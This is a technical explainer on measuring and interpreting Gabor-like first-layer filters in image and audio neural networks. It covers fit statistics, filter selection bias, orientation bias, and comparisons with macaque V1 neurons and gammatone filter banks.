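Two measures of fit are common. One is the error, which is the sum of squared differences between the weights and the fitted values, divided by the sum of squared weights. The other is the correlation *r* between the two sets of values. If both sets average zero and the amplitude is chosen to minimise the error, the error equals 1 − *r*². A fit with a correlation of 0.9 therefore has an error of 19%, so it can look better when reported as a correlation.

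A good score is weaker evidence when the filter is small. A linear model with 8 adjustable parameters would explain, on average, 8/121 or 7% of the squared weight in an 11×11 filter of pure noise. The figure is 16% for a 7×7 filter and 89% for a 3×3 filter, which has only nine weights. A Gabor function isn't linear, so these figures are rough guides, but they show why a near-perfect fit to a 3×3 filter is poor evidence that the filter is a Gabor function. The safest baseline is the score that the same program gets on random filters of the same size.

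The same problem affects significance tests. Bertoni and colleagues report that all their correlations are significant at *p* < 0.001. With 49 weights, a correlation of about 0.46 is enough to reach that level in the standard test, but the test assumes that neither set of values was fitted to the other. Fitting eight linear parameters to noise would give a correlation of around 0.4. Their mean correlation of 89.14% is far above both figures and is much better evidence than the *p*-values.

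### Shape numbers and bandwidth

A filter and an enlarged copy of it have different widths and frequencies, but the same shape. Multiplying width by frequency removes the difference:

nx = σx · f  and  ny = σy · f.

nx is the envelope's width measured in cycles of the wave. It doesn't change when the filter doubles in size, because σx doubles and f halves. A filter with nx = 0.5, like the 11×11 example, has two full cycles within two widths either side of its centre. A filter with nx = 0.1 has less than half a cycle there and looks like a blob if it is even. A large ny means long stripes. nx and ny can be used to compare filters measured in pixels with neurons measured in degrees of the visual field, such as those in Dario Ringach's data from macaque monkeys.

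The number nx also determines the bandwidth. The frequency response of a Gabor function, measured along the direction of its wave, is itself a Gaussian curve centred on f. At frequency F, its height relative to the peak is

exp(−2π²σx²(F − f)²).

Setting this to one half and solving for F gives F = f ± 0.187/σx. Bandwidth is usually expressed in octaves, where one octave is a doubling of frequency, so the next step is to take the ratio of the upper limit to the lower one. Multiplying both by σx gives

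bandwidth = log₂((nx + 0.187)/(nx − 0.187)).

For the example filter, the half-width of the frequency response is 0.187/2.5 = 0.075 cycles per pixel. The response falls to half its peak at 0.125 and 0.275 cycles per pixel, a ratio of 2.2, so the bandwidth is about 1.14 octaves. Movellan gives a median bandwidth of about 1.4 octaves for neurons in macaque V1, which corresponds to an nx of about 0.42.

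In the same way, ny determines how selective the filter is for orientation, with longer stripes making it more selective. Movellan's approximation for the range of angles that produce at least half the peak response comes to 2 tan⁻¹(0.187/ny), which is 41° for ny = 0.5 and 21° for ny = 1.

The octave formula fails for filters with few stripes. At nx = 0.187 the lower limit reaches zero and the bandwidth becomes infinite. For even filters the formula fails at a higher nx because, as MIT notes, an even Gabor function doesn't average zero unless its envelope is wide enough, whereas an odd one does. An even filter's response to uniform brightness, relative to its peak, is about 2 exp(−2π²nx²). This is 1.4% at nx = 0.5 and 34% at nx = 0.3, and it reaches 50% at about nx = 0.27. Below that value an even filter has no lower limit, although the formula still returns a bandwidth. Such filters are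 low-pass, and a study should count them separately instead of averaging their bandwidths with the rest.

Gabor fits also describe each filter separately, so they can fail to show how the filters in a layer relate to each other. Livezey and colleagues trained several versions of independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent patterns, on 8×8 patches of photographs. The fitted positions, orientations and widths looked similar across versions, but one version had learned pairs of nearly identical filters. The duplicates became obvious only when the researchers measured the angles between the weight vectors.

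### Where the parameters lose their meaning

Filters near the edge of a patch are a common source of bad fits. If the centre lies outside the patch, only one flank of the envelope is visible, and many different envelopes have nearly the same flank. On an 11×11 patch, an envelope 2.5 pixels wide and centred 2.5 pixels beyond the edge pixel has the same relative slope at that pixel as one 4 pixels wide and centred 6.4 pixels beyond it. They differ only in curvature, which a little noise can hide. At a frequency of 0.2, the first has an nx of 0.5 and the second an nx of 0.8, so an arbitrary choice between two good fits changes the reported shape considerably.

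Very small filters cause the opposite problem. An envelope 0.3 pixels wide and centred on a pixel falls to 0.4% of its peak one pixel away. The filter is then a single point, so almost any frequency and direction would fit it equally well. For filters two or three pixels across, several combinations of frequency and width may still fit about equally well.

For a round blob, f is close to zero, so the cosine is nearly constant and the function reduces to A cos φ times a Gaussian. For example, an amplitude of 1 with a phase of 0° gives the same filter as an amplitude of 2 with a phase of 60°. If σx and σy are also equal, rotating the filter has no effect, and the reported orientation depends only on where the search began. A histogram of orientations that includes blobs will therefore contain arbitrary angles.

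A low error doesn't rule out these problems. A Gabor function can fit a blob or a flank almost perfectly and still have meaningless parameters. Comparing fits from several starting points is a better check. If the error is the same each time but the parameters differ, the filter doesn't determine the parameters.

### Which filters a study keeps

Most studies therefore discard some filters before reporting the rest, and their rules vary.

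| Study | Filters | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertoni and colleagues, published version | 64, of 7×7 pixels | None stated | Mean correlation 89.14% |
| Bertoni and colleagues, preprint | 64, of 7×7 pixels | Keep the 48 best fits | Mean correlation 92.61% |

The two networks have the same layers but were trained differently. For the preprint, Bertoni and colleagues trained the ordinary weights first, then froze them while training extra connections between the first-layer units. For the published version, they trained all the weights together in the second stage, and for longer, so selection alone may not explain the 3.5-point gap. If the two networks' filters did fit equally well, the 16 discarded filters would have had a mean correlation of about 79%.

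Both figures probably make the first layers of ordinary networks look more Gabor-like than they are. Bertoni and colleagues placed a single 11×11 filter before the layer they fitted, to imitate the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station between the eye and the cortex. The layer's 64 filters therefore act on the output of that filter, not on pixels. Without the added filter, the layer contained a mixture of striped filters and blobs. Including it eliminated the blobs, although some filters still had complicated shapes that weren't Gabor-like. The mean correlation of 89% is good evidence that this network learned mostly Gabor-like filters, but it isn't an estimate for first layers in general.

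Studies of sparse coding often discard far more filters. In *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding*, Lian, Grayden and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 256 simulated simple cells on 16×16 patches. They dropped filters with an error above 40%, and those with a centre outside the patch or within one envelope width of its edge, which left 140 filters (55%). The error limit is generous, since 40% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* describes a spiking model of V1 and uses a stricter limit of 10%, which 369 of the model's 400 excitatory neurons (92%) met. Without the individual errors, we can't tell how either percentage would change under the other study's rule.

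Discarding bad fits is sensible if the aim is to describe the stripes of striped filters. Using the remaining filters as evidence that the network learns Gabor functions is circular, because they were kept for resembling Gabor functions. Individual examples have the same weakness, because they show that close fits exist but not how common they are. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020), for instance, shows several learned filters beside their fits, with differences barely distinguishable from zero.

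The edge rule also distorts the range of sizes. On a 16×16 patch, a round filter of width 1 is kept if its centre lies in the middle 14×14 pixels, which cover 77% of the patch. A filter of width 4 must be centred in the middle 8×8 pixels, which cover 25%. If a layer had equal numbers of both, with evenly spread centres, the sample would contain about three narrow filters for every wide one. Weighting each filter by the inverse of its chance of being kept would correct for this, so a wide filter would count as 4 and a narrow one as 1.3. Weighting can't correct for filters too wide to be kept at any position, because the sample contains none of them.

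Excluding small filters removes the other end of the range. Lörincz and colleagues, whose model has 4,096 filters on 16×16 patches, discarded filters at the edges and those with an envelope narrower than 0.3 pixels. They warn that their chart of nx and ny therefore shows too few filters near zero. They compare this chart with measurements from monkeys, and the missing filters belong in a region where the comparison is informative.

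A study can limit these biases by reporting how many filters each rule removed and plotting the fit errors of all filters, including the removed ones. It can also repeat its main analysis with a stricter and a looser limit. Discarded filters still have a Fourier transform, so the study can report their peak frequencies even if it can't report their Gabor parameters.

### Other functions that might fit as well

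A close fit shows that a Gabor function is a good description, but another function might do better or do equally well with fewer parameters. One rival family consists of the derivatives of a Gaussian. *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* models simple cells by taking a Gaussian, which may be elongated, and differentiating it *m* times in one direction. The first derivative is proportional to

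−x′ · exp(−x′²/(2σx²) − y′²/(2σy²)),

with one light lobe and one dark lobe, like a soft edge. The second derivative has three lobes, like a bar with flanks of the opposite sign, and each further derivative adds another lobe. *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* shows a simple cell that the first derivative describes well, and another in which the same function describes a contrast between red and green.

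Gaussian derivatives have no separate frequency parameter. The frequency response of the *m*th derivative across the stripes peaks at √m/(2πσx), so the width σx and the order *m* determine the frequency. If the direction of the derivative follows an axis of the envelope, the family needs six parameters, besides the choice of *m*: two for the centre, two widths, an angle and an amplitude. Gaussian derivatives also have a practical advantage. MIT explains that a weighted sum of two first derivatives of a round Gaussian, one horizontal and one vertical, exactly reproduces the first derivative in any other direction. Gabor functions allow only an approximation.

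The two families overlap, which complicates the comparison. As the frequency of an odd Gabor function approaches zero, sin(2πf·x′) approaches 2πf·x′, so if the amplitude grows to compensate, the function approaches the first derivative of a Gaussian. With the amplitude unbounded, a Gabor fit can therefore match any such derivative arbitrarily closely and can't do worse than the simpler function. But the fitted frequency will then be near zero, even though a filter with a width of 2.5 pixels, for example, responds most strongly at 0.064 cycles per pixel. When nx is small, it is safer to read the centre frequency from the filter's frequency response than from the parameter f.

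The other main rival is the difference of Gaussians, which describes round filters with a centre and a surround of opposite sign. *Learning parallel and hierarchical mechanisms for edge detection* gives its profile as

kc · exp(−x²/(2rc²)) − ks · exp(−x²/(2rs²)),

where x is the distance from the centre, kc and ks are the strengths of the centre and surround, and the surround's width rs is larger than the centre's width rc. With two coordinates for its position, it has six parameters and no orientation. It suits many of the blobs that give a Gabor fit trouble. The 11×11 filter that Bertoni and colleagues placed at the front of their network is an example. They fitted it with a close relative, the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which is the sum of its horizontal and vertical second derivatives. Adjusting a single width gave a correlation of 93.67%, higher than the mean for the eight-parameter Gabor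 fits to the next layer.

A fair comparison fits every family of functions to the same filters, with equally thorough searches, before discarding any filters. Removing filters with a poor Gabor fit first would bias the comparison towards the Gabor function. The weights should also be in the same units throughout, because undoing the whitening can change which family fits best.

The comparison must also allow for the number of parameters. The Bayesian information criterion does this by computing

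n · ln(E/n) + k · ln(n),

where n is the number of weights, E is the sum of squared differences and k is the number of parameters. The lowest score wins. To beat a six-parameter rival on an 11×11 filter, an eight-parameter Gabor function has to reduce E by about 8%. On a 7×7 filter it needs a reduction of 15%, and on a 3×3 filter 39%. The criterion assumes that the errors at different pixels are independent, which is doubtful for smooth filters. A direct alternative is to hide some of the weights, fit each function to the others, and compare how well they predict the hidden ones.

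## Orientation, scale, phase and colour across a layer

Fitting Gabor functions to AlexNet's 96 filters gives a table of 96 rows and eight columns. Researchers plot only a few columns at a time, so every plot omits some information. Some patterns in the plots come from the pixel grid and would appear even without training.

### Plotting a whole layer

A polar plot shows orientation and scale together by drawing each filter as a point. The point's distance from the centre is the filter's spatial frequency f, and its angle is θ, the direction in which the filter's wave varies. Because θ and θ + 180° are equivalent, a plot either shows every filter twice or uses only half the disc. The points lie where the blobs in each filter's Fourier plot would be, so the chart summarises those plots. An ellipse around each point, reaching 0.187/σx in direction θ and 0.187/σy at right angles to it, marks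 where the filter's response is at least half its peak. The layer responds weakly to waves that fall in the gaps between ellipses.

A logarithmic radius gives every octave the same width. On a linear radius, the ring from 0.2 to 0.4 cycles per pixel has 16 times the area of the ring from 0.05 to 0.1, although both span one octave, so ten filters in each would look crowded near the centre and sparse further out.

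Orientation repeats every 180°, so an ordinary average can be misleading. The ordinary average of 5° and 175° is 90°, although both are within 5° of 0°. Doubling the angles gives 10° and 350°, whose average direction is 0°, and halving that gives the correct average, 0°. But doubling hides a preference for the two *cardinal* orientations, horizontal and vertical, because 0° and 90° become 0° and 180°, which cancel out. Multiplying by four instead maps both to 0°. The average of cos 4θ over a layer is therefore a simple index of cardinal bias. It is 1 if all the filters are horizontal or vertical, −1 if they are all diagonal, and about 0 if they are evenly spread.

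*Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields* (Ringach, 2002) folds every phase into the range from 0° (even) to 90° (odd), so 150° becomes 30°. Folding treats a filter, its mirror image and its negative as the same shape. That suits a study of shapes, but in a network with ReLUs a filter and its negative are active for different inputs, so the unfolded phases are worth plotting too.

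The nx-ny plane plots the envelope's width against its length, both measured in cycles of the wave. Blobs lie near the origin, and filters with several long stripes lie far from it. A filter's position, orientation, size and phase do not affect where it falls in the plane, so two layers can look identical there even if one has only vertical filters and the other only horizontal ones.

A map of centres plots x0 against y0. In a fully connected layer or a patch embedding, it shows which parts of the input the filters cover. The map is less informative for a convolutional layer with a stride of 1, because moving a pattern one pixel within its filter just shifts the feature map by one pixel. AlexNet's filters move four pixels at a time, so two filters with the same pattern offset by one pixel sample different places and are not redundant.

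Researchers can also use fitted parameters to organise other measurements. In the network of Bertoni and colleagues, which has extra connections between first-layer units, each pair of filters has a 13×13 set of connection weights. They sorted the filters by fitted orientation and corrected each set of weights for the distance between the two fitted centres. For the filter they show, the favoured orientation then turned gradually with distance, along curves close to circular arcs. People group short line segments into contours in a similar way.

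### Limits set by the pixel grid

The limit of 0.5 cycles per pixel applies along a row or column, but diagonal waves can have higher frequencies. A checkerboard completes half a cycle per pixel both horizontally and vertically, so its frequency is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71 cycles per pixel. The outer boundary of the polar plot is therefore a square with its corners on the diagonals.

This boundary can create a false preference for diagonals. If the filters are pure noise, with peak frequencies spread evenly over the square, a thin wedge along a diagonal has twice the area of one along an axis. Diagonal filters are then twice as common as horizontal or vertical ones, and the average of cos 4θ is −0.14 instead of 0. Leaving out filters with peak frequencies above 0.5 cycles per pixel removes the effect.

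At low frequencies, a fit can't accurately measure a wave much longer than the filter. For example, two odd-symmetric waves that complete a quarter and a half of a cycle across an 11-pixel row differ in frequency by a factor of two, but both look like a slope from dark to light, and their correlation is 0.996. Below about one cycle per filter width, we may learn little more from a fitted frequency than that it is low.

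Small filters also have few distinguishable orientations. A filter *n* pixels wide can clearly separate two waves if their points on the polar plot are at least about 1/*n* apart. Half a circle of radius *f* has length π*f*, so it has room for roughly π*fn* distinguishable orientations.

| Filter width | One cycle per width | Orientations at f = 0.2 | Orientations at f = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels (VGG16) | 0.33 | 2 | 4 |
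| 7 pixels (ResNet) | 0.14 | 4 | 9 |
| 11 pixels (AlexNet) | 0.09 | 7 | 14 |
| 32 pixels (ViT-L/32) | 0.03 | 20 | 40 |

These counts include only filters that barely overlap. A layer can also contain filters at angles in between, and a Gabor fit can measure those angles more finely, but filters at neighbouring angles will respond to much the same edges. Edge filters of size 3×3 behave much like first derivatives of a Gaussian, and the derivative at any angle is a weighted sum of the same two. A dozen filters at different angles may therefore contain little more information about orientation than those two.

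### The first layers of AlexNet and InceptionV1

AlexNet's first-layer filters include striped patches at many angles and frequencies, and blobs of contrasting colours. The network was too large for one graphics processor (GPU) of the time, so its designers divided it between two, with 48 first-layer filters on each. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the filters on one GPU are largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other are largely colour-specific. This split appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, though which GPU held the colour-specific filters could vary.

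Restricted connections between the two halves produced the split. Each second-layer filter takes its 48 input channels only from its own GPU, and the third layer is the first to combine outputs from both. Filters that are useful together therefore have to be on the same GPU, which may be why the colour filters gather on one side. The division in AlexNet's best-known picture is partly a result of 2012 hardware. A version that runs on one GPU can learn both kinds of filter, but nothing sorts them into halves.

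"Largely" is a judgement by eye. The share of each filter's squared weight that is in colour would be a more exact measure. Two separate peaks in a histogram of those shares would show that AlexNet has two distinct kinds of filter, while a broad spread would show a gradual transition between them.

The kinds of filter are more consistent across networks than the strength of any particular filter. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compares four networks that differ in their random starting weights. All four learned edge filters and blobs of colour, but the most active edge filter was horizontal in two networks and vertical in the other two. The most active filters in the first network were uniform patches of black and blue, and the other three had no such pattern. A filter's activity depends on the photographs as well as its weights. Most of the energy in photographs is in gradual changes in brightness,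 so a low-frequency filter can be more active than a high-frequency one of the same strength.

AlexNet's first-layer filters also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite phase, so that one is light where the other is dark. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016) shows this by matching each filter with the one most unlike it. The paper attributes the pairing to the ReLU, which limits each filter to detecting one polarity of an edge. The pairing weakens in deeper layers.

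Some of this opposition would occur by chance, because the most opposite of 95 candidates is always somewhat opposite. For random filters with 363 weights, the cosine between a filter and its most opposite partner would typically be about −0.13. Real filters are smooth, which leaves them fewer ways to differ. If they varied in only 20 independent ways, chance alone would give about −0.5. Only values close to −1 are therefore good evidence of true pairs.

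InceptionV1's first layer also consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast filters, which respond to a change from one colour to roughly its complement, such as blue to yellow. Its filters look messier than those of most other image networks, with ragged stripes and uneven patches. This is probably because InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation and other techniques that make deep networks easier to train, so only a weak training signal reached its early layers. Its filters would get worse Gabor scores than AlexNet's, even though they belong to the same families.

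InceptionV1's Gabor filters also almost always come in opposite pairs, and some second-layer units add the outputs of such pairs. If a filter's weighted sum is *s*, its opposite's is −*s*. The ReLU sets the negative one to zero, so the two outputs add up to |*s*|. For example, the Sobel filter and its opposite give a total of 4 whichever side of the edge is bright. These second-layer units also add filters at slightly different phases, so they respond to an edge whichever side is bright and almost wherever it falls. Neuroscientists call similar neurons in the visual cortex complex cells.

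### Are horizontal and vertical filters more common?

Photographs of both natural and human-made scenes contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones (*The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources*). The same paper finds a similar pattern in how accurately the early human visual cortex encodes orientation. People and many animals also notice small changes in angle more easily near horizontal and vertical. There is little evidence that a network's first layer favours the same orientations, although that would be natural. The evidence is thin mostly because researchers have measured the responses of whole layers instead of the filters themselves.

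Bertoni and colleagues did use fitted weights. They describe the orientations of their 48 best-fitting filters as fairly evenly spread, but with so few filters only a large bias would have been visible. For *N* filters drawn from an even spread of orientations, the average of cos 4θ varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(1/(2*N*)), which is 0.10 for 48 filters. An average of 0.2 would be just enough to rule out chance at the 5% level. For a smooth distribution, that means horizontal and vertical filters are about 2.3 times as common as diagonal ones. Detecting an excess of 20% or so would take nearly 800 filters, pooled from many networks.

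In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, Henderson and Serences (2021) measured the responses of every layer of VGG-16. They filtered photographs so that each contained essentially one orientation, made 48 images for each of 180 angles, and repeated this with four sets of photographs. For each unit, they calculated the Fisher information, which measures how well the unit's output distinguishes two nearby angles. It is the squared slope of the unit's average response as the angle changes, divided by the variance of its responses to different images at the same angle. They then summed the values across the units in each layer.

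The first layer's total was nearly the same at all angles, and its units' preferred orientations clustered at apparently random angles. A clear cardinal bias began in the fifth layer and grew with depth. In networks trained on rotated photographs, the bias in the deeper layers also rotated, so the bias there came mainly from the training images.

When Henderson and Serences used plain gratings of 0.25 cycles per pixel instead of filtered photographs, many first-layer units did prefer horizontal or vertical, in about the same proportion as in later layers. They suggest that the filtered photographs consist mainly of low frequencies, to which small filters are less sensitive. At the lowest frequency they allowed, 0.02 cycles per pixel, one cycle is 50 pixels long, while a VGG-16 filter is three pixels wide.

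The pixel grid could be responsible for part of the grating result. Consider a diagonal filter with just two weights that aren't zero:

```
-1   0   0
 0   0   0
 0   0   1
```

The filter's response to a grating of 0.25 cycles per pixel that varies in direction θ has magnitude 2 |sin(90° × (cos θ + sin θ))|. This is 2 when the grating varies along the rows or columns, but only 1.59 when it varies along the filter's own diagonal. A test at this frequency would therefore count the filter as preferring horizontal and vertical. By contrast, the diagonal VGG16 filter whose weights appeared earlier responds more strongly along its diagonal (1.75) than along the rows (1.42) or columns (1.39). Testing a layer of random filters with the same gratings would show how much of the preference comes from the pixel grid.

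Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (*Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, 2022) slightly rotated a Gabor pattern and measured the squared change in each layer's responses in VGG16, a version of ResNet and a vision transformer. All three networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, especially in deeper layers. Networks with random or shuffled weights didn't show this bias. When they trained on photographs rotated by 45°, only part of the sensitivity moved to the diagonals, and they traced some of the remainder to the architecture. Pooling over overlapping squares of pixels, as AlexNet does, favours horizontal and vertical by itself.

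These measurements have little bearing on first-layer filters. For ResNet and the transformer, the "layers" are whole blocks, each containing several operations, so only the VGG16 results include the first layer alone. The waves in the test patterns were also 50 pixels long. Within three pixels, so slow a wave is just a slope in brightness, and an edge filter with direction θᵢ gives a response proportional to cos(θ − θᵢ). The squared change as θ turns is proportional to

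sin²(θ − θᵢ) = ½ − ½ cos(2θ − 2θᵢ).

Adding this up over any mixture of filters gives a constant plus a single wave that repeats every 180°. The total can peak at horizontal or vertical, but not both. The test therefore couldn't have detected a cardinal bias in VGG16's first layer, apart from effects of the ReLU and the bias terms.

The more recent *Orientation bias and abstraction in working memory* (2025) also examines responses, comparing the activity of convolutional networks and vision transformers as they process 144 natural objects, each rotated to 16 angles. A direct answer for the first layer would require measuring the orientation of each striped filter below 0.5 cycles per pixel in many networks, then repeating the analysis on random filters.

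### Comparison with neurons in V1

The best-known data for comparing learned filters with the brain come from Ringach's recordings of simple cells in macaque monkeys. Ringach showed each anaesthetised monkey a rapid sequence of gratings with random orientations, frequencies and phases, and worked out each neuron's receptive field from the gratings that preceded its spikes. Small eye movements can ruin such measurements, because many of the neurons prefer about 4 cycles per degree of visual field, and at that frequency a shift of one-thirtieth of a degree changes the phase by 48°. Ringach discarded 37 of 107 measurements for signs of instability, which left 70 neurons.

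Gabor functions fit most of these receptive fields well. In the nx-ny plane, the neurons lie roughly along a curve, from blobs near the origin to fields with several long stripes. Width and length rise together, so fields with many short stripes or a single very long one are uncommon. Jones and Palmer's measurements from cats follow a similar curve, shifted slightly towards fewer stripes. Ringach suggests that their method, which used small spots of light, may have missed the faint outer parts of each field.

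The phases form two clusters, one near even symmetry and one near odd (*p* < 0.02). Fields near the origin tend to be even, as blobs have to be, and neurons with sharper tuning tend to be odd. Earlier studies in cats found uniformly distributed phases. The disagreement could be due to noisier measurements or a difference between the two species.

Ringach then plotted the filters from two models trained on photographs, independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse coding. Neither matched the neurons. Both models produced filters with too many stripes and almost none of the blob-like, broadly tuned fields common in V1. The ICA filters differed little in shape apart from position, angle and size, so they formed a tight cluster. The sparse coding filters varied more and, like the neurons, tended towards odd phases.

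This result counts against those particular models more than against the idea behind them. Ringach warns that the shapes depend on the choice of images, how they are prepared and the algorithm used, and calls it premature to reject the theories. Later models match the measurements more closely.

One of them is the 2025 spiking model in *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, by Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues. Its connections change with the timing of spikes rather than by gradient descent on an overall error. It learned blobs as well as striped fields. The 369 excitatory neurons that met its 10% error limit lie in the same part of the nx-ny plane as the cat and monkey neurons, but do not cover the whole measured range.

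Ruslim and colleagues estimated the fields in that comparison from the model's responses, not from its weights. They showed the model 100,000 images of random noise and averaged them for each neuron, counting an image more if it made the neuron fire faster. The average also includes the effects of the model's simulated retina and of the connections between its neurons. This makes the comparison with Ringach's measurements fair, since those also come from responses. Plotting AlexNet's raw weights beside the same monkey data would compare two different quantities, although the difference should be small for units that are nearly linear.

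Overlap in the nx-ny plane is also a weaker result than a match between distributions. If a model's filters all fell in one corner of the monkey data, they would overlap with it completely but in the wrong proportions. The monkey sample also has gaps, since a sample of 70 neurons has a 6% chance of missing a shape that makes up 4% of the population, so a few filters where Ringach found no neurons shouldn't count much against a model.

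Even a full match in shape, phase and orientation would not show that a network and the brain learn in the same way or from the same kind of input. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) cites 1986 work by Ralph Linsker in which a layered network developed oriented filters from random noise. Matching distributions show that a model's assumptions are sufficient to produce V1-like filters, but other sets of assumptions may produce them too.

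Lindsey, Ganguli and Deny (2018), in *Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code*, trained networks to classify objects and varied the number of units in the early layers. With many more units than pixels, those layers learned oriented filters like those in V1. With very few, they learned round filters with a centre and an opposing surround, like those of the neurons that send signals to the brain through the narrow optic nerve. The task was the same, so a resemblance to V1 may depend as much on the size of a layer as on the task.

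## Filters learned from sound waveforms and other time series

A sound recording is a list of air-pressure readings, or samples, and speech researchers usually take 16,000 of them per second. A first-layer filter that acts on a recording is a short waveform. It has a position in time, a frequency (here in cycles per second, or hertz), a width, a phase and a strength, but no orientation or colour. Researchers can compare the learned filters with well-known curves from the filter banks that sound engineers modelled on the human ear.

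### Plotting waveforms and frequency responses

The simplest plot draws each filter's weights against time, showing how the filter begins and dies away. Some filters are recognisable at once. In *Audio Transformers*, Verma and Berger (2021) trained a network to recognise everyday sounds from patches 400 samples long. Its 2,048 first-layer filters include pure sine waves, detectors for sudden or gradual onsets, and smooth humps like the windows engineers use to fade out the ends of a segment.

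For hundreds of filters, a matrix of frequency responses is easier to read. Each filter gets one column, in which brightness shows the size of the response at each frequency, from low at the bottom to high at the top. The columns need sorting. *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor* (Vieting, Schlüter and Ney, 2023) sorts them by peak frequency and breaks ties by the frequencies at which the response has fallen by 3 decibels, to 71% of its peak.

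A set of band-pass filters then forms a bright curve that rises from left to right. The curve is shallow where many filters cover a narrow range of frequencies and steep where a few cover a wide range. The curve's thickness shows the filters' bandwidth. A flat step means several filters share a frequency, and a second bright spot in a column means one filter responds to two frequency bands.

Random filters sorted by their peak frequencies also give a rising line, so the evidence of learning is the curve's shape and how dark the rest of the plot is. In *End-to-end Source Separation with Adaptive Front-Ends* (2017), for example, the filters are packed more densely at low frequencies than at high ones, but they are noisy and each respond to several frequencies.

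In one dimension, the Gabor function has five parameters instead of eight:

```
g(t) = A · cos(2πf·(t − t0) + φ) · exp(−(t − t0)²/(2σ²))
```

Here t0 is the centre of the envelope in time and σ is its width. The half-peak bandwidth is 0.375/σ, as for image filters, so a σ of 2 milliseconds (32 samples) gives about 187 Hz. Audio researchers usually read the centre frequency and bandwidth off the frequency response, or build the function into the network so that training adjusts f and σ directly. They seldom fit the function to trained filters.

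### The mel scale and gammatone filters

The mel scale comes from listening experiments and spaces pitches so that equal steps sound equally large. One common version converts a frequency f to 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700) mels. On this scale, 1,000 Hz is 1,000 mels and 8,000 Hz is 2,840 mels. If 40 filters are spaced evenly in mels from 0 to 8,000 Hz, about 14 lie below 1,000 Hz, compared with 5 if they are spaced evenly in hertz. The scale is a useful but inexact reference for hearing. Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021) point out in *LEAF* that researchers have revised it several times and couldn't replicate the experiments behind it.

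Gammatone filters describe the shape of the ear's filters as well as their spacing. Ditter and Gerkmann (2019), in *A Multi-Phase Gammatone Filterbank for Speech Separation via TasNet*, write the waveform as

```
γ(t) = a · t^(p−1) · exp(−2πb·t) · cos(2πf·t + φ)
```

where p is the order of the filter and b sets its bandwidth. The width of the ear's filter at frequency f is roughly 24.7 + f/9.265 Hz, which is 133 Hz at 1,000 Hz and 888 Hz at 8,000 Hz. Ditter and Gerkmann use an order of 2 and set b to this width divided by 1.57. At 1,000 Hz, the envelope then takes 1.4 milliseconds to rise from half its peak to the peak, and 3.2 milliseconds to fall back to half.

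A Gabor function has a symmetrical envelope, so it can't reproduce this sharp attack and slow decay. *Fitting Auditory Filterbanks with Multiresolution Neural Networks* (2023) shows the mismatch in networks trained to imitate gammatone filters. Reversing a gammatone in time gives it a slow attack and a sudden end but doesn't change the magnitude of its frequency response. A sorted matrix can therefore show that a layer has the spacing and bandwidths of a gammatone bank, but checking for the same asymmetry requires looking at the waveforms.

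### Short filters have coarse frequency resolution

As with image filters, a waveform filter can clearly separate two waves only if they differ by at least about one cycle over the filter's length. At 16,000 samples per second, this minimum difference is about 16,000/N Hz for a filter of N samples, or 40 Hz for 400 samples and 1,600 Hz for 10.

The same calculation shows roughly at what frequency a filter can be as narrow as the ear's. The last column of the table gives this frequency, at which the ear's filter width equals the resolution.

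| Filter length | Duration | Resolution | Can match the ear's filter width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 samples | 25 ms | 40 Hz | Above about 140 Hz |
| 256 samples | 16 ms | 63 Hz | Above about 350 Hz |
| 160 samples | 10 ms | 100 Hz | Above about 700 Hz |
| 10 samples | 0.6 ms | 1,600 Hz | Nowhere below 8,000 Hz |

The same limit applies to fixed filter banks. *ISAC* (2025) describes a bank whose spacing follows an auditory scale at high frequencies but is linear at low ones. Shortening the filters from 256 samples to 128 and then 64 widens the linear part each time.

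This limit explains much of what the first layer of wav2vec 2.0 looks like. The model learns from unlabelled speech by predicting masked stretches, and its first-layer filters are only 10 samples long. One cycle of a typical man's voice at 133 Hz lasts 120 samples, so a filter covers a twelfth of it. Such a filter can distinguish only six frequencies between 0 and 8,000 Hz, the highest frequency the sampling rate can represent.

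Vieting and colleagues trained the waveform-processing part of wav2vec 2.0 for speech recognition on 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks. Its first-layer filters have wide bands, with centre frequencies spaced roughly evenly in hertz. This spacing makes sense because no filter can be much narrower than 1,600 Hz, so crowding the filters together at low frequencies would gain little resolution.

About 14% of the filters peak at 0 Hz and another 10% at 8,000 Hz. Peaks at these frequencies are likely when filters are short. The response of any real-valued filter is symmetrical about both frequencies, and if an even filter has a slow wave, its two mirror-image peaks are close enough to merge into one at 0 Hz.

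The first layer of a version pre-trained on the same recordings without transcripts looks very similar, as expected if the filters' length largely determines the plot. Later layers cover longer stretches of sound (20 samples in the second layer and 240 in the sixth), so finer frequency resolution has to come from them. When Vieting and colleagues fed pure tones through the whole front end, the preferred frequencies of its outputs were less evenly spaced than those of the first layer.

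They also trained a front end with 150 first-layer filters of 160 samples each. These resemble a gammatone bank much more closely, with many filters at low frequencies and wider bands at high ones. The filters suppress sounds outside their bands less well than gammatones do, and several have no clear band. The 10-sample filters in wav2vec 2.0 are too short to form a gammatone bank however they are trained, so this contrast isn't evidence that its training favours a different frequency scale.

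### When neighbouring channels hold neighbouring frequencies

Sorting the filters discards their original order, which can occasionally be informative. In *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025) built a speech front end with 128 first-layer filters, each 256 samples long. Six convolutional layers follow, with kernels that cover three time steps and three neighbouring channels. The first-layer filters started from random weights and became band-pass filters much like gammatones. In the unsorted plot, centre frequencies rise or fall steadily across runs of neighbouring channels.

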